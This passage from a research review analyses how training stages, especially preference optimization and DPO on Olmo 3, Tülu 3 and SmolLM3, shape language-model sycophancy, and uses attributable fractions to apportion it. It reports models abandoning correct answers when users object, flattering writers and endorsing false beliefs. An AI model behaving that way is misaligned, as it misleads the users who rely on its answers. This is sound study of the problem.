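Olmo 3's average ELEPHANT score rose by only 4 points during DPO, but individual behaviors changed more. On the forum posts, the rate at which the model comforted the writer rose by 14 points and the rate at which it avoided direct guidance rose by 18, while the rate at which it accepted the writer's premise fell by 17. Whether DPO made Olmo 3 more sycophantic toward these writers depends on which of the three behaviors matters most.

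### Looking for sycophancy in the training data

Yang and colleagues also looked for the data that might be responsible. Their method begins with a direction in the activations of the finished model, similar in spirit to the persona vectors of Moskvoretskii and colleagues. They took 450 opinion questions and ran each one through the model twice, first with the letter that agrees with the user as the answer and then with the other letter. At each layer of the network they recorded the activations **a** at the answer letter and averaged the differences:

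**v** = (1/450) Σᵢ [**a**(promptᵢ, agreeing letter) − **a**(promptᵢ, other letter)].

Both runs use the same prompt, so the difference reflects the answer. The agreeing answer was A on exactly half of the questions, so **v** doesn't just capture a preference for one letter.

A direction can separate two sets of activations without influencing what the model writes. To check for this influence, the researchers added multiples of **v** to the activations while the model answered 300 other questions, and chose the layer where this changed the answers most. The steered models then replied to 20 invented users, one of whom wants praise for a wedding toast that compares marriage to a dishwasher. A language model rated each reply's sycophancy from 0 to 100. At full strength, steering raised the average rating from 23.0 to 49.5 in SmolLM3 and from 21.5 to 41.8 in Tülu 3, but only from 27.2 to 28.0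 in Olmo 3.

Finally, they ran samples from the training datasets through the finished model. For each example x they averaged the activations over the response, or over the whole text for pretraining data, and computed

s(x) = (**ā**(x) − **μ**) · **v̂**,

where **μ** is the average over all the sampled training data and **v̂** is **v** scaled to length 1. A positive score means that an example lies further along the direction than the average example does.

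By this measure, preference data were not consistently more sycophantic than SFT data. The average scores were equal in SmolLM3 (0.025), higher for preference data in Olmo 3 (0.066 against 0.052) and higher for SFT data in Tülu 3 (0.014 against 0.001). Counting repeated passes through the data, SmolLM3 trained on 43 times as many SFT examples as preference pairs, Olmo 3 on 17 times as many and Tülu 3 on 7 times as many. The four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all SFT datasets. Yang and colleagues infer that models may get most of their exposure to sycophancy during SFT.

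They call this evidence suggestive but not causally definitive, because a projection describes how a finished model represents a text. Determining the text's effect on the model would require training a model without it.

Data volume is also a doubtful guide to influence, because preference optimization learns from the contrast between two responses. In all three families, the chosen responses scored higher along the direction than the rejected ones, so the preference data favored that direction. The method doesn't establish how many SFT examples have the same effect as one preference pair.

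The high-scoring datasets raise a more basic doubt about whether the direction measures sycophancy. In Olmo 3, the top one consists of mathematics problems about invented people. In a typical example, a farmer called Mr. Johnson doubts a news report about the weight of cattle and weighs his own herd, and the response explains how to calculate the change without flattering him. Yang and colleagues observe that high-scoring data often contain named people and cheerful words, neither of which amounts to sycophancy. They also found that strong steering made the models answer "Agree" even when the user's own view called for "Disagree", so the direction partly captures a tendency to say "Agree". In Tülu 3, scoring the datasets with the base model and its own direction produces a quite different ranking (the rank correlation is 0.18). The paper's benchmark scores are much stronger evidence than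 these dataset scores.

### Thirty lineages and a planted answer

Three models are too few to show which of these patterns are general. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) measured 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, 504 of them from the middle of pretraining. They wrote the model's first answer themselves to make such different models comparable.

In one of the 240 moral scenarios, the narrator bakes cookies with peanuts for a friend who has a deadly nut allergy. The prompt asks whether this was wrong or acceptable. The researchers insert "wrong" as the assistant's verdict in one run and "acceptable" in another. The user then states an opinion, challenges the verdict without offering another ("Are you sure?"), or makes a neutral remark about looking at the question again this evening. The researchers then measure the probabilities the model assigns to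 "wrong" and "acceptable" for its second verdict. Every checkpoint therefore gets the same initial verdicts, regardless of what it would have answered itself, and the same plain "User" and "Assistant" labels.

Let flip(r, u) be the probability that the second verdict differs from the planted verdict r after the user's turn u. Capitulation to a stated opinion is then

S = ½ Σᵣ [flip(r, opposing opinion) − flip(r, neutral remark)],

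where the sum runs over the two planted verdicts. The subtraction matters because models also change their verdicts when nobody objects. At the end of the first stage of pretraining, Olmo 3 7B did so with a probability of 0.46. Huang and Cai measure deference separately, by holding the planted verdict fixed and switching the side that the user takes.

In most lineages, both kinds of yielding were present before post-training, but they appeared at different times. K2-Horizon 3.7B yielded from its first available checkpoint and showed no steady trend over the next 52. Apertus 8B's score stayed low throughout pretraining, then rose from 0.10 to 0.27 during SFT. In Olmo 3 7B, S jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, when instruction data entered the mix.

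The published flip rates imply that the Olmo 3 jump came from both a rise in switching under opposition, from about 0.70 to 0.91, and a fall in switching after the neutral remark, from 0.46 to about 0.32. Deference barely changed in single messages, where the model had no earlier answer to defend. The model seems to have been learning a conversational pattern in which an assistant keeps its answer when nobody objects and changes it when somebody does. If so, its sycophancy would be partly a by-product of learning to take part in a dialogue.

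The timing suggests that the instruction data caused the jump, but does not prove it. Other ingredients changed at the same time, and Apertus's yielding stayed low until SFT even though its pretraining mix also contained instruction-like text. Huang and Cai say that they locate changes but do not isolate their causes. They could also observe the jump only with the plain labels, because the early Olmo 3 checkpoints failed a comprehension test in the chat format.

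After the base model, yielding increased in some lineages and decreased in others. Across 29 lineages, the median absolute change in S between the base and released models was 0.11. From the same Olmo 3 7B base, S fell in the Instruct version and rose in Think, the version trained to reason at length. But on a second set of 240 questions about factual claims, S rose in both, from 0.39 to 0.50 in Instruct and to 0.68 in Think. As with mathematics and medicine in SycEval, later training could make a model yield less on one subject and more on another.

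### Which questions a model yields on

A model's average sycophancy score can stay the same across a training stage even if the questions on which it is sycophantic change. Suppose a model gives in to the user on questions 1 to 50 of a hundred-question test before the stage and on questions 51 to 100 afterward. Its score is 50 percent both times, so the stage appears to have had no effect, even though it changed the model's behavior on every question.

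To detect such changes, Huang and Cai record how strongly pressure affects the model on each question, measured in log-odds. They call the resulting list of 240 numbers an item map. Two checkpoints might have similar maps simply because both are unsure about the same questions, so the researchers first try to predict the released model's map from an earlier checkpoint's answers *without* pressure. Then they add the earlier checkpoint's own map and see how much the prediction improves on questions held out from the fitting:

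I = 1 − (squared error with the map) / (squared error without it).

If adding the map reduces the squared error from 100 to 15, then I = 0.85. A value of 0 means the map did not reduce the error, and the released model's own map would score 1.

The next table gives I for maps of capitulation to a stated opinion. A sibling is a model trained from the same base in a different way.

| Released model | From its base | From its own SFT checkpoint | From its own DPO checkpoint | From the best sibling |
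|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| Olmo 3 32B Instruct | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.21 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| Tülu 3 70B | −0.01 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.44 |

The base models' maps barely predict which questions will move the finished model. In the Think models, the final pattern is nearly complete after SFT, while in the Instruct and Tülu models much of it forms between SFT and the end of DPO. Models trained from the same Llama-3.1 base can also differ widely. In the peanut cookies example, an opposing opinion raises the probability that Hermes 3 switches its verdict from 0.12 to 0.94, but for Meta's instruct model the probability rises only from 0.49 to 0.60.

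A DPO checkpoint surely predicts the finished model well partly because little training separates them, so the high figures in the DPO column don't prove that DPO created the pattern. But checkpoints that are close in training don't necessarily have similar maps. During pretraining of the OLMo, Apertus and SmolLM3 models, neighboring checkpoints typically predicted each other with an I of only 0.01 to 0.13. K2-Horizon's maps were more stable in mid-training, but they also predicted little about the released model.

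Exceptions show that the training recipe matters. OLMo-2 32B acquired most of its final map during RLVR. The five Olmo 3 RL-Zero models, which went straight from the base to reinforcement learning, kept much more of the base's pattern. When the maps for all the user's lines were pooled, the base's map predicted theirs with an I between 0.33 and 0.94. The RL-Zero results suggest that reinforcement learning need not rearrange a model's weak points, although SFT and DPO usually did.

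Huang and Cai identified the 20 percent of questions on which the released Tülu 3 70B was most sensitive to pressure, then tried to find them using other models. Of the questions picked using its own DPO checkpoint, 90 percent were in that group, compared with 50 percent for a sibling and the 20 percent expected from chance. An auditor who knows where a sibling fails therefore has only a rough guide to where the model in question fails.

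Any claim that a released model inherited its sycophancy from pretraining also needs qualifying. The averages suggest that a general readiness to yield may well come from pretraining, but pretraining mostly does not determine which questions the model yields on.

### What a difference between checkpoints measures

Write Y(A, B) for a model's score after stages A and B, and Y(A, B, C) for its score after a further stage C. The difference between the two checkpoints is

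Y(A, B, C) − Y(A, B).

This is the effect of stage C, as the developers ran it, on a model that had already gone through the earlier stages. The same stage could have a different effect on a model that had been trained differently beforehand.

Measuring a stage's effect therefore requires the score of the checkpoint it started from. SFT raised SmolLM3's SycEval score from 24.5 to 53.4, an effect of +28.9 points. Subtracting the base score from 53.4 instead gives −12.5, the joint effect of mid-training and SFT. Similarly, Huang and Cai note that Olmo 3's Instruct version began SFT from the Think version's SFT checkpoint, so the step from "base" to "SFT" in Yang and colleagues' table covers two rounds of fine-tuning. Their dataset scores cover only the second round.

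Checkpoints must also be tested in the same way if the difference between their scores is to measure the effect of training. Yang and colleagues used a different prompt format for the base model than for its first chat checkpoint, so the difference between those two scores includes the effect of the format change. Each difference also usually comes from a single training run. The error margins in both papers reflect variation among questions or answers, not how much the result would change if the developers repeated the stage with a different random seed, so small differences, such as the 3.3 points that DPO added to Olmo 3's SycEval score, may not be reliable.

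SmolLM3's SycEval score changed by −41.4 points in mid-training, +28.9 in SFT, −5.4 in preference optimization and −5.4 when Hugging Face averaged several copies into the final model. These add up to the total change of −23.3, but they would do so whatever the three scores in between were, because each of those scores is added once and subtracted once. The sum is therefore not evidence that each stage has a fixed effect of its own.

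## What does preference optimization do to sycophancy?

The usual case against preference optimization comes largely from Anthropic. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained with human feedback, and found sycophancy in every one. When a user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions. Tests of finished assistants can't show which stage of training made them sycophantic, so the researchers also examined the preferences themselves.

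### What human raters prefer

Their data came from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers choose the more helpful of two responses. GPT-4 compared the responses in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a model of the crowdworkers' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σᵢ αᵢφᵢ).

Here φᵢ is 1 if response A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight αᵢ measures how much the feature matters, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) converts the sum into a probability.

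Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response crowdworkers preferred. But no feature changed the probability that they preferred a response by more than about 6 percentage points, so between two otherwise equal responses, they would choose the one that agreed with the user at most about 56 percent of the time. They also favored truthful responses, which works against agreement when the user is wrong.

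Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and had the reward model behind Claude 2 score different replies to a user who believed them. It scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a correction without an explanation 95 percent of the time. A correction that explained the user's error usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45 percent of the time. The researchers had used another reward model to pick each sycophantic reply from 4,096 candidates, so an ordinary model would seldom produce one as persuasive.

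The changes during RLHF itself were mixed. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model increasingly tailored its feedback on a text to whether the user liked it, and more often repeated a user's misattribution of a poem. In an earlier 52-billion-parameter model, tailored feedback and deference to suggested answers increased, but misattributions showed no clear trend. When Sharma and colleagues sampled up to 32 responses from a model and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest, both deference and misattributions fell. Because sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, they inferred that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed, and claimed only that human preferences were likely part of the cause.

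Their analysis of HH-RLHF also doesn't separate agreement with users who are right from agreement with users who are wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction in three datasets: HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena (votes by users of a public website) and Community Alignment (choices by annotators in five countries). A language model rated how far each response validated the user's claim and judged whether the claim deserved validation. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred response was the more validating one, minus the share in which it was the less validating one.

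| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 points | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for validation is weak and is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. That describes HH-RLHF well but Chatbot Arena less well, since the largest gap they list for Chatbot Arena is for invalid moral claims. A developer who trained on Chatbot Arena votes would have more reason to worry about sycophancy than one who used Community Alignment, although the researchers didn't train models to check this.

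### From reward to behavior

How a small preference in the data changes a model's behavior is a mathematical question, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out for an idealized version of RLHF. As described earlier, RLHF looks for the model π that earns the highest average reward r after a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the starting model π_ref. (The paper's own β is the inverse of this one.) For a given prompt, the solution is

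π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The reason is that the objective equals β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*) for any π. The first term is fixed, and the second is at its best, zero, when π = π\*.

So ideal preference optimization only reweights responses that the starting model could already give. If one response's reward is β higher than another's, its probability relative to the other increases by a factor of e, about 2.72.

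Now take a prompt in which the user holds a false belief. Let A(y) be 1 if the response agrees with the belief and 0 if it corrects the user. Training then changes the probability of agreement by

Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / Z ≈ Cov(A, r) / β,

where the covariances are over the starting model's responses and the approximation holds when optimization is weak. Because A is either 0 or 1,

Cov(A, r) = p(1 − p)(r̄₁ − r̄₀),

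where p is the starting probability of agreement and r̄₁ and r̄₀ are the average rewards of agreeing and correcting responses. This gives the paper's mean-gap condition: weak optimization increases agreement exactly when agreeing responses earn more on average than correcting ones. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero for a model that almost never agrees with the false belief, so training then has little to amplify.

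Strong optimization can reverse the increase in sycophancy that a little training on the same reward produces, because the exponential gives great weight to rare, very high rewards. Suppose agreeing responses always get a reward of 1, while corrections get 0 nine times in ten and 5 the tenth time. Agreement has the higher average reward (1 against 0.5), and with weak optimization (β = 10) its odds rise by 4 percent. With strong optimization (β = 1), the few high-reward corrections dominate and the odds of agreement fall by 83 percent.

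### The same training on different starting models

The effect of the starting model is easiest to see when only two responses are possible, one agreeing and one correcting. Dividing the formula for one by the formula for the other cancels Z:

p′/(1 − p′) = p/(1 − p) · exp(Δ/β),

where p′ is the probability of agreement after training and Δ is the reward of agreeing minus the reward of correcting. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(Δ/β), whatever they were before. If Δ equals β, the multiplier is 2.72:

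| Agreement before training | Agreement after training | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 1.7 points |
| 10% | 23.2% | 13.2 points |
| 30% | 53.8% | 23.8 points |
| 60% | 80.3% | 20.3 points |
| 90% | 96.1% | 6.1 points |

The same preference training adds about 2 percentage points to the sycophancy rate of a model that starts at 1 percent and 24 points to that of a model that starts at 30 percent. Neither increase would occur if the developers skipped preference training, but the size of the increase also depends on the starting rate, which results from an earlier training stage.

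Real models can agree or correct in many ways, so the multiplier is the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing responses divided by its average over the corrections. The starting model determines which responses enter those averages, so it can affect the multiplier too. In the misconception experiment, Claude 2's reward model nearly always scored persuasive agreement above a bare correction, but usually scored it below a correction with an explanation. Optimizing that reward could therefore make a model more sycophantic if supervised fine-tuning had taught it to correct people curtly, but less sycophantic if it had learned to explain its corrections.

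### How raters' bias enters the reward

The usual method of fitting a reward model to people's choices assumes that

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)),

so the difference between two rewards is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer the first response. Shapira and colleagues average these log-odds over pairs with one agreeing and one correcting response. If the reward model fits people's choices exactly, the result equals the gap r̄₁ − r̄₀. Raters who favor agreement by this measure therefore produce a reward that favors agreement.

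Preference optimization can amplify a slight bias in raters' choices. If raters choose agreement over correction 56 percent of the time, the odds are 56 to 44, or 1.27. In the two-response case, training multiplies the model's odds of agreeing by 1.27 raised to the power 1/β, which is 1.27 when β = 1 but about 11 when β = 0.1. The larger multiplier would raise a model's rate of agreement from 1 percent to 10, or from 30 percent to 83. So the modest effects Sharma and colleagues found in human choices don't guarantee a modest effect on a model. However, their 56 percent applies to equally truthful responses, and a response that endorses a false belief is usually less truthful than one that corrects it.

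Weak optimization can reduce agreement even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose raters choose agreement 60 percent of the time in nine-tenths of the pairs, but in the remaining tenth the correction is so good that they choose it 99 percent of the time. Agreement wins 54 percent of all comparisons, but the average log-odds of choosing it are slightly negative, so weak optimization reduces it.

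Shapira and colleagues checked how often real reward models favor agreement. They took prompts in which a user expressed a doubtful view or challenged an answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with three public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of several responses increased sycophancy, as the theory predicts, and on the rest it reduced sycophancy. The score gaps might partly reflect style, because the researchers used different instructions for the two sets of responses, one to support the user's view and one to put accuracy first. The researchers conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote a prompt also judges the responses, because that person is more likely to share its misconception.

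The rater can also be a language model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used one as the judge when they trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct by reinforcement learning. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make the judge favor sycophancy. For each value, they trained one copy of the model with a rubric that prioritized it and another with a rubric that prioritized its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the first group wrongly agreed with users on 39.9 percent of test prompts and the second on 36.9 percent. For all 20 values, the copy trained to prioritize the value had the higher rate, and the average difference grew throughout training, from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 3.0 at the end. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. Since every copy started from the same model, the experiment shows that the reward affected sycophancy,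 but the effect was small even with values chosen to produce it.

### Swapping the teachers of Olmo 3

The largest experimental effects come from the preference data of Olmo 3. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often models abandoned correct answers when a user objected. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all 49 of their models had answered correctly, and 11 objections, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake", none of which named another answer. Olmo 3 7B Instruct abandoned 12 percent of its correct answers after SFT, 32 percent after DPO and 33 percent at the end of training.

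Nearly all the DPO data came from the two sources described earlier, with about 125,000 pairs each. In the "delta-learning" pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one. The GPT-judged pairs used responses from 23 models. Blank and colleagues ran DPO on each source separately, starting from the SFT checkpoint. The GPT-judged pairs alone raised capitulation to 21 percent. The delta-learning pairs alone raised it to 35 percent according to the main text, or 38.1 percent according to the appendix.

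Then they reversed the delta-learning labels, so that the small model's responses became the preferred ones. Capitulation fell to 0.6 percent, below the starting model's 12 percent. Both runs used the same starting model, prompts and pair of teachers, so the direction of the preference must account for the difference. Reversing the labels isn't a practical remedy, however. It lowered accuracy on the full exam from 57.7 to 39.3 percent, partly because many replies reached the length limit before giving an answer.

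Qwen3-32B itself capitulated on only 13.6 percent of the questions, so its student became far more sycophantic than either teacher. This makes sense given what DPO optimizes. The reward that best explains the delta-learning labels is

log [p_C(y) / p_R(y)],

the logarithm of how much likelier the chosen teacher C is than the rejected teacher R to write response y. Qwen3-32B gives in to an objection about 23 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Capitulation is therefore highly characteristic of the preferred teacher, even though neither teacher does it often. DPO trains the student on what distinguishes the teachers, and the student can take that difference further than the preferred teacher does.

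To test this account, Blank and colleagues trained 15 more models with different pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio of the two teachers' capitulation rates predicted the student's rate well, with an R² of 0.76, which means that it accounted for about three-quarters of the variation. But the fit depends heavily on one unusual teacher. A recalculation from the rates in the appendix gives an R² of only about 0.2 for the ten pairs that don't include Qwen3-0.6B. The pairs that the researchers tried in both directions show why:

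| Teachers and their own capitulation rates | Student's rate, larger teacher preferred | Student's rate, smaller teacher preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%), Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (44.9%), Llama-3.2-1B (24.2%) | 22.2% | 5.1% |
| OLMo-2-32B (27.1%), OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | 11.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%), Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 24.5% | 6.6% |

In the OLMo-2 pair, the smaller model is the more sycophantic teacher, and preferring it produced the more sycophantic student. That supports the account of Blank and colleagues over a simple effect of size. The last pair is evidence against their account, because preferring Qwen3-14B doubled the student's rate even though that model is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3-4B. Some other difference between larger and smaller models probably also transfers and makes students more likely to revise their answers. The choice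 of teachers clearly changes the student's sycophancy, but the teachers' own sycophancy explains only part of the change.

### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

The preference data contain almost no examples of the behavior they produce. Only 4 percent of the pairs involve multi-turn conversations, and a search of these found 11 in which the user corrected the model on a fact. None showed a model abandoning a correct answer. Across all the pairs, a language model labeled 5.9 percent of chosen responses and 6.4 percent of rejected ones as agreeing with the user's stance. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen one only 10.6 percent of the time.

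These preferences appear to discourage sycophancy, so a check for biased raters would find nothing wrong. The reweighting formula still applies to DPO, but the relevant reward is the one that training implies for the *test* prompts. When a user objects to a correct answer, the contrast between the teachers can favor giving in, even though nobody preferred a sycophantic response. This is a second route to sycophancy, besides the human bias that Sharma and colleagues and Shapira and colleagues describe.

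The contrast between chosen and rejected responses is important to the rise in capitulation. When Blank and colleagues used only the chosen responses, for supervised fine-tuning, capitulation rose to just 21 percent, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. Six other methods that learn from both chosen and rejected responses all raised it to at least 32 percent. A developer who read only the chosen responses would therefore miss much of the data's effect on the model.

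Filtering the data didn't help either. The researchers scored each pair by how closely the difference between its two responses matched the change in the model's activations during DPO. In earlier work, discarding the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs had reduced a different unwanted behavior by 63 percent. Here, discarding as many as 60,000 pairs did not reduce capitulation. Training on the 25,000 delta-learning pairs that seemed most likely to teach sycophancy increased capitulation little or no more than training on 25,000 random pairs. Capitulation grew steadily with the number of random pairs, from 14 percent with 10,000 to 27 percent with 50,000 and 33 percent with 100,000. Each pair seems to contribute a little, so there is no small set of bad examples to remove.

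DPO can also reduce sycophancy. In the official 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, whose preference data came entirely from a GPT judge, capitulation fell slightly during DPO, from 11.4 to 7.0 percent. Blank and colleagues then kept the prompts but replaced the responses with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B. Starting from the same SFT checkpoint, DPO on this data raised capitulation to 27.0 percent. Whether DPO made Tülu 3 more or less sycophantic thus depended on which models wrote the responses. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that preference optimization increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons.

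### What the experiments leave open

Comparing the SFT and DPO checkpoints shows only that capitulation rose during DPO, not which component of the stage raised it. Blank and colleagues repeated the stage with one component changed and showed that the choice of teachers and the contrast between their responses caused most of the rise. They also showed that a developer could have run DPO on Olmo 3 without increasing capitulation.

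The experiments didn't vary the starting model in the same way. Every run began from the SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 or Tülu 3, and all the students had 7 or 8 billion parameters. No run applied the preference data to a base model or to a model whose fine-tuning had made it more or less willing to yield. The experiments therefore measure what different preference data do to these two models, but not how much of the effect the models' earlier training made possible.

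The Olmo 3 SFT checkpoint was more vulnerable to some objections than to others. With one wording, the model abandoned 1.1 percent of its answers before DPO and 9.1 percent afterward. With another, the figures were 8.2 and 43.3 percent. DPO multiplied the odds of abandoning an answer by about nine in both cases, but added 8 points in the first and 35 in the second, much as in the two-response calculation. For other wordings, the multiplier ranged from about 1.5 to 34, so a developer couldn't have predicted the results from the SFT rates alone.

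When the user objected and named a wrong answer, DPO had almost no room to increase capitulation. Across six such wordings, the SFT checkpoint already gave in 97.5 percent of the time, compared with 96.7 percent for the DPO checkpoint. This may be why Yang and colleagues saw so little change in Olmo 3 during DPO on SycEval, where the rebuttals name a wrong answer. A researcher who tested only bare objections would attribute most of the model's capitulation to DPO, but would attribute none of it to DPO after testing only objections with a named answer.

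Blank and colleagues didn't test the base model, and SFT may have suppressed a tendency that DPO then revived. The Olmo 3 7B base model already yielded readily on Huang and Cai's moral questions, and the full Instruct training made it yield less. Their test differs too much from the bare objections to show whether the base model would give in to those too, but if it did, part of the 20-point rise during DPO would be a return to earlier behavior.

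## What does it mean to attribute a share of a behavior to one stage?

Anyone who says that most of a model's sycophancy comes from one training stage is dividing that behavior among its causes. Epidemiologists do the same when they estimate how much lung cancer is due to smoking. Their standard measure is the attributable fraction, the proportion by which an outcome would fall if one cause were absent and nothing else were deliberately changed.

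Benichou (2007), in *Biostatistics and epidemiology*, gives an invented example in which 40 of 100 people with some exposure fall ill, compared with 20 of 100 people without it. Let R₁ be the risk of illness with the exposure and R₀ the risk that the same people would have had without it. The attributable fraction is

(R₁ − R₀) / R₁ = (0.40 − 0.20) / 0.40 = 0.50.

If the exposure is the only relevant difference between the groups, half of the illness among the exposed people would not have occurred without the exposure.

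R₀ is hard to determine because it is the risk the exposed people would have had without the exposure, which nobody can observe. The risk among the 100 other people serves as an estimate. Suppose the exposed people also smoke more, and 30 of them would have fallen ill anyway. The true fraction is then (0.40 − 0.30) / 0.40, or 25 percent, even though the data are the same.

The share attributed to an exposure also depends on how the exposure is removed. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, discusses estimates of the deaths due to obesity in the United States. The number of deaths would change by a different amount if people lost weight by eating better and exercising than if they lost it through liposuction. The number of deaths due to obesity is therefore unclear until someone specifies what would happen instead.

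### From patients to test questions

The terms carry over to language models as follows:

| In epidemiology | In a study of training |
|---|---|
| Person | A test item: a question together with what the user says about it |
| Population | All the items in the test |
| Exposure | One stage of training |
| Case | An item on which the model gives in to the user |
| Risk | The share of items on which the model gives in |
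| R₁ | The score of the model that went through the stage |
| R₀ | The score it would have had without the stage |

For preference optimization, R₀ is easy to find if the alternative is to stop training after SFT, because it is then the score of the SFT checkpoint.

Yang and colleagues found that DPO raised Olmo 3 7B's score on SycEval from 60.5 to 63.8 percent, which gives an attributable fraction of

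(63.8 − 60.5) / 63.8 = 5 percent.

Blank and colleagues found that the same stage raised the model's rate of capitulation from 12 to 32 percent, which gives

(32 − 12) / 32 = 62.5 percent.

(Their unrounded figures, 12.5 and 31.6, give 60 percent.) Both calculations are correct and concern the same two checkpoints. They differ because the tests count different things.

The main difference is in what the user says. Every rebuttal that counts toward this SycEval score names a wrong answer, but none of the 11 objections behind the 12 and 32 percent rates does. On the six objections by Blank and colleagues that do name one, the rate went from 97.5 to 96.7 percent during DPO, which gives a fraction of −1 percent. Over all 17 objections, the rate rose from 42.5 to 54.6 percent, which gives a fraction of 22 percent. A researcher could get any fraction between −1 and 60 percent by changing the mix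 of objections, without changing the model.

SycEval similarly mixes subjects. During DPO, Olmo 3's score rose from 46.9 to 53.5 percent on mathematics and fell from 86.7 to 82.2 percent on medicine, so DPO's share of the final score is 12 percent for mathematics and −5 percent for medicine. The combined share is positive largely because about two-thirds of the rebuttals that count toward the score concerned mathematics. If the two subjects had equal weight, it would be about 1.5 percent.

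The tests also differ in which questions they include. The SycEval score counts only challenges to correct answers, so it covers somewhat different questions for the SFT and DPO checkpoints. Blank and colleagues avoided this by using the same questions for every model, but only 1,032 of the exam's 14,042 questions were answered correctly by all 49 models. Their 60 percent therefore describes objections to answers on easy questions, and the fraction might differ for questions on which the model is less confident.

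All of these fractions compare DPO with no DPO, but a developer may care more about the comparison with DPO on different preference data, which changes R₀. When Blank and colleagues trained only on the pairs that a GPT model had judged, capitulation was 21.1 percent. So a third of the finished DPO checkpoint's capitulation, (31.6 − 21.1) / 31.6, is attributable to the developers' decision to use the other pairs as well. Training only on those other pairs led to 38.1 percent, and reversing their preferences led to 0.6 percent. Compared with the reversed preferences, 98 percent of the finished checkpoint's capitulation is attributable to preferring the large Qwen model's responses over the small one's. As in Levine's point about obesity, the share due to DPO is undefined until someone specifies the alternative.

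### Negative fractions

In SmolLM3, preference optimization lowered the SycEval score from 53.4 to 48.0 percent. The attributable fraction is

(48.0 − 53.4) / 48.0 = −11 percent,

which means that the score would have been 11 percent higher without the stage. A negative fraction isn't a share of anything, and Benichou points out that it has no lower limit. When Blank and colleagues reversed the preferences, capitulation fell from 12.5 to 0.6 percent, so the attributable fraction was about −2,000 percent.

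For an exposure that protects people, epidemiologists can use the prevented fraction instead:

(R₀ − R₁) / R₀.

This is the share of cases we would expect without the exposure that were prevented by it, and it can't exceed 100 percent. It is 10 percent for SmolLM3 and 95 percent for the reversed preferences. Both figures are net effects. For example, preference optimization may have made SmolLM3 give in to some rebuttals it had previously resisted, while making it resist a larger number of others.

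### Where sycophancy starts

Zero is a natural starting point for a disease, because it means nobody is ill. Many sycophancy scores have no natural zero. On the opinion test that Yang and colleagues used, for example, the neutral score is 50 percent.

If z is the score that indicates no sycophancy, the attributable fraction becomes

(R₁ − R₀) / (R₁ − z).

DPO raised Tülu 3's agreement with users' opinions from 84.8 to 92.0 percent. This 7.2-point rise is 8 percent of the final score, or 17 percent of the 42.0 points by which that score exceeds the neutral level of 50 percent. The second figure is better here because it excludes agreement that would occur by chance, which is not sycophancy.

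The choice of z can matter much more than this. ELEPHANT measures how often a model accepts the premise of a forum post whose writer the forum has condemned. In Olmo 3, DPO lowered that rate from 87.7 to 70.5 percent. If z is zero, DPO prevented 20 percent of the behavior. But people replying to the same posts accepted the premise 64.6 percent of the time. If z is that human rate, Olmo 3 was 23.1 points too accepting before DPO and 5.9 points afterward, so DPO removed 74 percent of the problem. The human rate is a debatable standard, because people flatter each other too, but zero is clearly worse, because an adviser who rejected the premise of every post would be wrong much of the time.

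Neither SycEval nor the test by Blank and colleagues has a neutral point of this kind, but the rate at which a model changes its answer after a neutral remark, which Huang and Cai subtract, could serve as one. If Olmo 3 would have changed 5 percent of its answers after such a remark, both before and after DPO, the fraction from the rounded figures would rise from 62.5 percent to 20/27, or 74 percent.

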